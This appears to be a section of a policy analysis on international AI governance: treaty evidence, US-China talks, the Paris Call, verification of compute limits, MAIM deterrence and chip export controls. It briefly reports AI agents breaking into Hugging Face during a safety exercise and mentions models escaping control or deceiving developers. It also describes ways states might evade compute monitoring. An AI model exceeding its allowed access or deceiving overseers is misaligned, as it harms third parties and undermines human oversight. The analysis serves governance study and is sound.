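The Biological Weapons Convention fits this argument well. It required little of the United States, which had already given up the weapons, and much more of the Soviet Union, which cheated. The INF Treaty is better evidence that treaties can bind states, because both countries destroyed missiles they had only recently deployed. But Gorbachev also wanted to reduce tension and military spending, so the treaty may not be the only reason they did so. Adevărul's summary attributes the cut of about 80 per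 cent in American and Russian nuclear stockpiles since the 1980s to arms-control agreements, but the Cold War ended in the same period, which may also explain part of the cut.

### The measured effects of treaties

Researchers need to compare outcomes with and without a treaty to separate its effect from what its members already intended to do. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) collects the studies that tried to do this. Hoffman describes the ten-year project in an article for Democracy Without Borders. The team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties, then combined the results of the 82 better-quality studies in a meta-analysis.

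Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Global Strategy Lab's *Most existing international treaties do not work*, a summary from Hoffman's research group, reports no measurable progress from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea or security. Of the four treaty design features the researchers compared, only enforcement mechanisms showed the potential to make treaties in these fields more effective. York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) gives financial sanctions and expulsion as examples of such mechanisms. Expulsion is a form of the outcasting that Hathaway and Shapiro describe.

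The finding on enforcement probably did not arise by chance from searching through the data, because an earlier protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already included a plan to compare treaties by the strength of their enforcement. But treaties with penalties may also differ in other ways from those without. For example, governments that accept penalties may have been more committed from the start, in which case adding the same penalties to another treaty would achieve less.

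Reciprocity may explain why trade treaties do better. According to *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, so a country that breaks its promise can lose what it received in return. Human-rights treaties involve no such exchange, because a government gains nothing by mistreating its own citizens in reply to another government's abuses. In disarmament, every state has an interest in whether the others comply, so inspection matters a great deal.

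The result for security treaties needs particular caution because a study can fail to measure an effect that exists. Researchers cannot observe how the Cold War would have gone without the INF Treaty, for example. The result also averages treaties that had inspectors with treaties that did not. Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties worked mainly through socialisation, as governments absorbed shared standards, and less through later legal steps. This gives some support to Wendt's view that states can learn to treat one another differently.

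Two states' relations with other countries may also affect how well a treaty between them works. *Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements* examines agreements between pairs of states on defence activities such as joint exercises and arms sales, and finds more cooperation when the two states have extensive ties to the same third countries. Those were agreements to work together, which is easier than agreeing to hold back against each other. The United States and China also share few close defence partners, so such ties would probably help them little.

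Treaties differ from company regulation in who can end the restraint, and that difference is the important one for premise 5. The June 2026 order kept Fable 5 offline for 19 days, and Lutnick, not Anthropic, decided when to lift it. The New START limits lasted far longer, 15 years, but the American government freed itself from them by letting the treaty expire and declining an offer to extend the limits.

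A limit on frontier AI would also be a deep agreement, because both governments want the technology and are spending heavily to get it. By Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's reasoning, it would need stronger penalties than most treaties have. If breakout is possible, detection would also have to be much faster than it was with the 9M729, when 11 years passed between the first suspected tests and the American withdrawal.

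## Agreements between states on AI and how they could be checked

By December 2026 neither the United States nor China had publicly promised the other that it would limit the training of AI models. Governments had agreed to hold talks, warn each other of accidents and work towards common tests. None of the new agreements is legally binding. The Council of Europe's convention on AI binds states that ratify it, but exempts national defence.

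### The US-China dialogue

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first round of talks in September 2026. The White House said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the summit that followed to create a channel for communicating about serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. China's foreign ministry described the same results but used the term "AI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

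Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent wanted the channel to cover both AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups, according to now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. In October Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out an agenda for the next round of talks, reprinted in 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would define what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side failed to report. Until they settle these points, nothing either side does would clearly break the agreement.

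Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

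The two governments had scheduled the next formal round of dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether it took place, and no result is publicly known. Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, wanted them to go further and discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

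### The Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit

Nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November (full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or xAI. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. By 23 November, President Macron of France counted 18 leaders and 11 companies as signatories.

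Developers who sign the Paris Call commit to disclosing their models' known risks and to building mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". The June order against Anthropic did not cover that stage, though under the Call developers still decide when to use the mechanism. Governments commit to giving whistleblowers confidential channels. The signatories only recognise the value of sharing information about incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text provides for no penalties, inspectors or ratification procedure. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks enforcement power.

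Macron wants to make acceptance of these principles a condition of access to markets. If governments did this, they would be enforcing the declaration through their domestic laws, and a company that refused would lose customers. The penalty would not affect a state programme that sold nothing abroad.

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, "within the next year" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The measures he listed include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already told reporters, "It's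 not a treaty, it's not regulation". The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and left out military AI (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

The summit's Call to Action mainly urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A testing laboratory in Barbados could help the country decide which models to buy, but it could not examine a model that an American or Chinese ministry does not share. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to the plan. Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

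### Why a promise between states needs domestic law

An incident channel connects two governments, but most incidents start inside companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and could then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the agents had attacked a Chinese power company instead, American officials could have spent that week truthfully telling Beijing that they knew of no American operation, and Chinese officials would have had little reason to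 believe them.

American reporting rules do not yet fit a channel to Beijing well. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The reports go to a state emergency office, but the channel is the federal government's responsibility. Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour. That rule covers attacks on networks, but would not cover a model that deceived its developers during a test without breaking into anything.

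Older treaties depend on domestic law in the same way. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty bans the member from doing. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons keep accounts of their nuclear material, which international inspectors check. A government without the power to inspect its own AI companies could not give that power to foreign inspectors.

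A legislature can also withhold the power to inspect. The American law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention lets officials seek a warrant if a site's owner refuses an inspection, but it also lets the president turn inspectors away if he thinks a visit may threaten national security. The same exception in an AI treaty would let a president keep inspectors out of the laboratories that most worry rival states.

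A government's power over companies (premise 2) affects how well governments can restrain each other (premise 5), though the argument about an AI race treats the two separately. A government that licenses training runs and receives prompt reports from its companies can offer a rival more than one that relies on voluntary accords and so can promise only to ask its companies to cooperate. If the government runs the programme itself, it no longer needs to pass laws to learn about an accident, but the officials who report the accident abroad may be the ones responsible for it.

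### What a treaty would have to contain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the most detailed drafts. MIRI is an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Its proposed coalition would start with the United States and China, and would measure training by the number of arithmetic operations involved:

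- Members would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23.
- They would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24.
- They would move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared sites that inspectors could monitor.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The ban would therefore start at a twentieth of that amount. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train better ones by the same methods.

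The limit of 16 chips follows from the ban. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. A laboratory could therefore keep a cluster of that size without inspection and have little chance of training a banned model on it.

That calculation holds only while training methods stay the same. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that takes 8 × 10^24 operations to train today could be matched two years from now with 10^24. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient or help people evade inspection. Members would have to monitor researchers as well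 as machines, which many scientists would resist.

If a state tries to build superintelligence in breach of the draft treaty, the treaty allows other members to disable its facilities, by sabotage or military force if necessary. Its strongest penalty is therefore something states can already do on their own. A shared definition of a breach might still make a response quicker and less likely to surprise the target.

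Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a less drastic agreement in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, under which developers could train above a threshold if they passed audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk became unacceptable. The institutes would in effect be using their governments' authority over companies, so the plan would work less well for state programmes, where an institute might have to order its own government to stop.

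MIRI's researchers acknowledge that states lack the political will for their agreement. They think it would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but that depends on whether inspectors could detect cheating.

### How inspectors could detect cheating

*Verification* is how one party to an agreement checks that the others are keeping it. The speeds in the table are rough because no state has yet inspected another's AI programme under a treaty.

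| Method | What it could detect | Likely speed | What the inspected state reveals | Ready today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Chips missing from declared sites | Months | Purchases, production and stocks | Partly |
| Satellites and electricity data | Large undeclared data centres | Months, sometimes during construction | Little that others could not already see | Yes, for large sites |
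| Site inspections | Extra chips or altered equipment | Days or weeks after a request | Layout and total computing power | Mostly, if states consent |
| Monitoring how chips are used | Banned training at declared sites | Hours or days | Possibly model weights and training methods | No |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Unpredictable | Anything the staff know | Partly |
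| Espionage | Secret projects and plans to cheat | Unpredictable | Nothing voluntarily | Yes, but unreliable |

Combining methods should catch more breaches. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, RAND, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks for sites with thousands of chips. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people. If each layer missed 30 per cent of breaches and their failures were fully independent, all six would miss the same breach less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The true figure would be higher, because a government that controls the building, the staff and the police could probably defeat several layers at once.

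#### Chips and data centres

Inspectors could begin by comparing the number of AI chips a country has made or bought with the number at its declared sites. This is easier because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, but some chips already go missing through smuggling. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, the Center for a New American Security (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

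American export controls may make counting AI chips harder. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own supply. An American company's sales records don't cover chips China makes for itself, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories. China would reasonably demand the same access to factories that supply the United States.

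Chips could also report their location. Nvidia has developed optional software that uses delays in network signals to estimate where a chip is. But Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking features and back doors in its H20 chips. A government that suspects a rival of spying on it through a chip won't trust data from that chip to verify a treaty, so the two sides would probably have to design and test the monitoring equipment together.

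Satellites can find a large data centre without anyone's consent. A secret training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold at which California's law starts to apply, would need about 32,000 H100s to finish in 90 days at 40 per cent efficiency. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much as a small city. Analysts can look for new substations, cooling units and waste heat.

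A government might hide such a site inside a steelworks, which already uses a lot of power, or divide the work among several places. *DiLoCo* (Google DeepMind, 2023) reported that eight groups of chips could train a model together while exchanging 500 times less data than usual. The models were small, so the result doesn't prove that a state could train a frontier model this way, but it does make a rule that counts only large buildings less reliable.

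#### What a cluster was used for

Even a complete list of chips does not show what they are doing. The same cluster can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a banned model in the afternoon. Shavit (2023) proposes a way to check in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of the data and instructions used in each training run.
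3. Inspectors pick chips at random and ask the developer to show which run produced the fingerprints.
4. They repeat parts of that run and check that the results match.

Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a fraction f of the chips hold evidence of banned training and inspectors choose n at random, their chance of finding at least one that holds evidence is about 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 1 per cent of chips hold evidence, a sample of 300 would give a 95 per cent chance, whether the site had 30,000 chips or 300,000. These figures apply only if the evidence is intact and inspectors know about every chip.

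Repeating a training run would normally reveal the model and how its developer trained it, which is what a rival wants to steal. The two countries could instead run the check on a sealed cluster that both had examined, and release only a pass or fail result. Nobody has yet shown that such a system can withstand a hostile government. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to extract keys that protected supposedly secure computing, and a state that owns the building can attempt much more.

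Simpler devices might be ready sooner. Training a large model usually requires many chips to exchange data quickly, so limiting the connections between groups of chips could greatly slow training while still letting each group serve customers. Power sensors might also detect the steady pattern of electricity use during training. Both methods have become less reliable because reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, involves generating many answers. This can produce sensor readings similar to those from ordinary use. Baker and colleagues conclude that many of the technologies they describe still need building or rigorous testing.

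#### People and intelligence

Staff can reveal activity that sensors miss. An engineer knows whether the official records match the work, and might report a new training method that uses too few chips to attract attention. The reporting channels promised in the Paris Call would help in countries that honour them. For secret military programmes, a treaty would also need to offer whistleblowers safety abroad and let inspectors interview staff without managers present.

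Intelligence agencies will try to watch a rival's programme whether or not there is a treaty. Their evidence is hard to use because publishing it may expose the person or intercepted message it came from. A body of technical experts trusted by both sides could examine evidence privately, though each government would still decide whether to believe the findings.

### Reasons to doubt that states will agree

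Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks relations between the United States and China may not allow much more than the modest results of the September summit. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each side may therefore expect that a limit would make it lose the race. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and on 16 November his Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips it rents in other countries.

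Although these are strong reasons to expect no treaty soon, they are weaker reasons to put off work on verification. McGuire himself thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly if leaders later want a stronger agreement. Governments could start by testing inspection equipment on their own data centres, where they need nobody else's permission. If an accident then changed their leaders' minds about a treaty, they would already have some evidence about what works.

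One risk of starting small is that an incident channel may let leaders say they are dealing with AI while they continue to race. Another is that a state could use an exchange of testing methods to learn where its rival's models are strong. Neither risk seems serious enough to justify giving up a way to explain an accidental attack. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful during a crisis if both sides protect sensitive information.

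### Whether detection would be fast enough

Whether cheating would be detected in time depends on how a state cheats. To hide a new site of 32,000 chips, it would have to acquire the chips, build or convert the premises and then train for three months. This would probably take more than a year, with several chances of discovery through satellites, suppliers and informants. Detection might be fast enough even compared with the 18 months that Gan's racing labs need.

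Misusing a declared site would be much quicker. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent efficiency could complete 10^26 operations in 29 days, and newer chips would need less time. Inspectors who came every two months might find that the run had already ended. Continuous monitoring could warn them within days, but it is not ready. A state could also expel inspectors and train openly. Other states would know at once but would have only about a month to respond.

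A secret improvement in algorithms is even harder to detect. It might come from a small team with little computing power, and the result can be copied to another machine in minutes. MIRI's proposed ban on research would prohibit such work, but detection would depend mostly on whistleblowers and spies, and nobody can promise how soon they would succeed.

Detecting a treaty violation promptly helps only if governments then act quickly. The United States did not do so when it suspected Russia of breaking the INF Treaty. Under an AI treaty, officials would need to agree in advance on what evidence is sufficient and what they will do within days of receiving it.

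With the tools available in late 2026, verifying that a large data centre had shut down would be much easier than verifying what a working one was computing. Its electricity use would fall, its cooling equipment would stop, and inspectors could seal the chips. Two frightened governments could probably check a temporary shutdown of their largest known sites within weeks of agreeing to it. But the shutdown would also cut off services that hospitals, companies and armies use every day, so both governments would face pressure to end it almost as soon as it began.

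## Deterrence, sabotage and economic pressure between states

A state that catches another breaking an AI agreement can threaten to damage its AI programme or cut off its supplies, and it can make the same threats where no agreement exists. This is self-help in Waltz's sense, and the leading AI powers cannot escape it by refusing to sign agreements.

A threat from a state differs from an outside authority's order because the state is also in the race. When Lutnick restricted Fable 5, his department had no competing model that would benefit. If China sabotaged an American training run, Chinese developers would catch up while the Americans repaired the damage. The Chinese government would also decide for itself whether the run had been dangerous enough to justify the attack. American officials would have good reason to doubt that China had acted for safety, and unlike Anthropic, they could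 retaliate.

### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is meant to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, and Schmidt used to run Google. Their reasoning about what states will do has five steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
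2. Its rivals could not rely on its promise to use that power peacefully.
3. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too, so they have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.
4. They will therefore spy on the project and disable it if it seems close to completion.
5. Because each state expects this, none openly tries to gain dominance through AI.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They say a state that started one could pull far ahead of rivals that had been only months behind.

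The threats escalate in stages, and the other side has a chance to stop at each one. A state begins with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage that spoils training runs, and then to open cyberattacks. The next stage is physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and the last is threats to targets unrelated to AI.

MAIM is also a policy for making this situation more stable. Governments would tell each other which activities would provoke sabotage. They would build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also avoid protecting the centres so heavily that only a missile could stop the work. Finally, they would help each other distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary AI service, first through talks and later through inspections.

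### Whether a rival can see the danger coming

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), researcher David Abecassis tests the proposal against general research on deterrence. A threat works only if the target cannot reach the forbidden result without crossing a line that the threatening state can observe and both sides understand. The threatening state must also be able and willing to act, the damage must outweigh what the target hopes to gain, and the target's leaders must take such damage into account.

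He considers the line the weakest part. Training a model to write better software usually also makes it better at AI research, so a rival has no separate project to watch. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after training. A state could also move towards full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Its rival might then recognise the recursion only when little time was left to stop it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that the process may already have begun, since AI agents now do much of the programming at AI companies.

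In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies, like treaty inspectors, could count chips and data centres but miss a better algorithm. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them, although American agencies had followed Chinese AI for years.

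Arnold describes two ways such ignorance could end badly. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and attack. Or they might miss a new kind of model and do nothing while China gained a decisive lead. If missing the danger seems much worse than a false alarm, each side will be tempted to strike on weak evidence. Spying may add to the tension, because a spy who measures a rival's progress can also steal the rival's work.

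Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which is enough time to respond. They also argue that a red line can be inexact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has brought down the American power grid.

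Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) compare vague red lines to legal terms such as "reasonable", which influence how people behave despite being vague. But in a legal dispute, a court decides what was reasonable, and both parties have to accept its decision. Under MAIM, the attacker decides whether its rival's work had become intolerable, and the rival is free to disagree. The comparison therefore assumes an authority over both parties, which states lack.

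Their better argument is that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Frightened governments might attack even without such a doctrine, and discussing red lines beforehand could prevent some mistakes. That is a good reason to hold the talks, but it doesn't make the threat reliable.

### Whether sabotage would work and last

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is easy to sabotage. The hardware costs billions of dollars, and the data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. Security at most AI companies was lax when the two wrote, and improving it would slow a company down in the race.

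Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers monitor training runs closely, and if someone corrupts a run, they can go back to an earlier saved copy. Malicious software could destroy chips, as the Stuxnet worm destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, but Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges within its reach. Data centre staff could stop a similar attack by turning off the power. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both carried on more slowly.

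Missiles would do more lasting damage, but they would have to hit many targets. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A country that finished building its AI before the attack might also be able to prevent it.

Some simple arithmetic shows how well sabotage would have to work. Let G be what a state expects to gain from a successful bid for dominance, compared with holding back, and let C be what it loses if sabotage ruins the bid. If q is the probability that sabotage succeeds, the bid is a bad gamble when

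qC > (1 − q)G, which means q > G/(G + C)

If G is 100 and C is 10, sabotage has to succeed more than 91 per cent of the time to deter. C is likely to be small because, as Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues point out, a state that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival destroyed it. The attacker can raise C by threatening targets unrelated to AI. If C rises to 100, sabotage only has to work slightly more than half the time, but the threat is much closer to a threat of war. Abecassis also describes this choice between a weak threat and a dangerous one.

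Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project. Threats tied to the riskiest methods could steer a rival towards safer ones, and a rival that protected itself against sabotage would have less money for research. Those protections would also reveal that the rival meant to continue, which would give others time to decide what to do. These effects are real, but they slow a race much less than the word "deterrence" suggests.

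Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor gives some support to both sides. It destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then expanded a secret weapons programme. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed did much more than the bombing to end that programme. An AI project that survived an attack would probably also become more secret and harder to judge.

### Whether the fighting would stop

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is fairly sympathetic to deterrence but describes how it could become unstable. If a country made its data centres resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, its rival could threaten them only with missiles, and would lose the milder options that could serve as a warning without starting a war.

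Governments have strong reasons to remove those rungs anyway. The security that keeps out Chinese saboteurs also keeps out criminals who want to steal a dangerous model. Most American data centres belong to private companies, which are unlikely to leave them vulnerable to reassure Beijing. Karl Mueller, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), notes that a government "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure".

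A country that is losing the race might not have much fear of retaliation that targets only AI. If both sides lose a year's work, the leader loses more, so Mueller and his RAND colleagues think the laggard might accept the exchange. To deter the laggard, the leader would have to threaten something the laggard values more than its AI programme, which again brings the two countries closer to war.

Covert attacks can also be blamed on the wrong state. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who is responsible. But the victim will still look for someone to blame. If escaped AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face damaged a Chinese data centre during a crisis, Chinese officials could easily mistake the damage for the first step in an American escalation.

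Mazarr and his colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia. Recent precedents don't settle whether they are right. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Hendrycks and Khoja cite American action against Iran's programme as an analogy for MAIM. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A strike on data centres in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory, and nobody knows how far it would escalate.

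### Why nuclear deterrence is a poor model

The name MAIM recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after being hit first. Each side had to refrain from attacking, and there would have been little doubt about whether an attack had happened. Under MAIM, the forbidden activity is a research programme that changes every week and has no clear end point. A government must decide to attack based on a forecast, before the harm occurs.

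Nuclear deterrence worked because a first strike could not succeed, and Mazarr objects that MAIM turns this upside down by making first strikes part of the system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the nuclear case in a formula. A first strike becomes worth attempting when the value of victory reaches

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

Here π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the destruction the attacker suffers if it fails, and I is the fixed cost of acting. With I = 1 and D = 100, victory must be worth 102 if the strike has an even chance of success, but 910 if the chance is one in ten. As π approaches zero, the required value grows without limit. A country with missiles hidden on submarines can therefore wait rather than rush to strike first.

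The same paper argues that waiting offers no such safety in a race to AGI, because the country that comes second has nothing left to retaliate with and suffers as much as the winner if the winner loses control. MAIM's threat has to work before any country reaches AGI, which is why the doubts about detection and sabotage matter so much.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two kinds of deterrence differ and say that critics should judge MAIM as a form of pre-emption. MAIM also has a more modest aim, which is to hold back the most dangerous projects for some years until states can build something more reliable. By that standard, even partial success would be worthwhile.

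The argument depends on AI being able to overcome nuclear weapons. James Fearon, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that it will not. An attacker would have to find every missile and submarine, could not test its plan in realistic conditions, and would face decoys and command systems disconnected from any network. Even a country with a far stronger economy could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one.

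If Fearon is right, being second in AI is damaging but survivable, and neither racing nor sabotage makes much sense. But governments act on what they believe, even if it is wrong. Mueller recommends that the leading country avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces, but admits that companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

### Chip export controls

The United States has been slowing Chinese AI development with export controls rather than military or cyber attacks since October 2022, when the Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. It could do this because almost everyone depends on a few companies for these chips and tools. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips in the United States, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only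 company that makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced ones. China never agreed to the controls, but it could not replace these suppliers quickly.

These restrictions come closer to real control than anything MAIM offers. They operate every day, they don't require proof that a particular Chinese project is dangerous, and a government can tighten or relax them without crossing a border. They are also closer to Abecassis's recommendation to draw red lines early, at chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, because a rival can observe those more easily than a model's abilities. But he wants to prevent the development of advanced AI everywhere, while Washington restricts its rival and lets its own companies continue.

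#### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

People who doubt US chip export controls often cite DeepSeek. It trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, far fewer than American companies were using for their largest models, and partly made up for this with better algorithms. But Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules, and Washington banned its sale to China only in October 2023. R1 is therefore better evidence of what a skilled team could do with chips that were legal for a time than of how well the stricter later controls work.

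Chinese developers themselves report a shortage of computing power. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model knew less about the world than the leading American models because it was trained with less computation. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20 per cent. He said serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, leaving little for research.

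Despite the controls, the gap stayed small enough for a Chinese company to build Kimi K2.7, which reproduced the Fable 5 exploit in Anthropic's tests.

Export controls have probably made Chinese AI development slower and more expensive without stopping it. Nobody can measure the delay precisely, because nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done with unlimited chips. Smuggling, computing power rented abroad and chips stockpiled before each new rule have weakened the controls.

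#### A supplier can lose its hold

American policy has also changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government stopped sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. It allowed them again in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. A government competing with another state has to weigh its lead against its companies' profits, so it may sell exemptions that a regulator concerned only with safety would have no reason to sell.

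Supporters of chip sales, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that China is easier to influence if it depends on American technology than if it makes its own. The argument has some merit, because each restriction gives Chinese companies a guaranteed market for domestic chips. By late 2025, Chinese officials were discouraging purchases from Nvidia even when Washington permitted them. Huawei now sells AI chips made in China, although Chinese factories must use older machines. As China replaces more American suppliers, American threats to cut it off will become less effective.

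But every advanced chip sold adds to the computing power available to Chinese developers now, and China's dependency on those chips does not slow anyone unless the United States uses it. Using that leverage early may be sensible if the dangerous period in AI is a few years away, but if it is twenty years away, Washington may have used up most of its leverage by then.

China also has leverage. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and many weapons. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on their export, and Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. After he met Xi in South Korea at the end of that month, China suspended the new controls for a year. The United States in turn suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China had in effect made the United States withdraw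 a rule by restricting its supplies, which a company cannot normally do to its regulator.

### Whether pressure gives anyone more time

Threats are most useful against a state that openly seeks dominance. A government that announced a crash programme, gathered its chips in a few enormous sites and cut off talks would alarm its rivals, give them targets and unite them against it. Economic pressure works best on a rival that still depends on foreign suppliers. It is therefore better suited to smaller countries with no chip industry than to China, which depends on foreign suppliers less each year.

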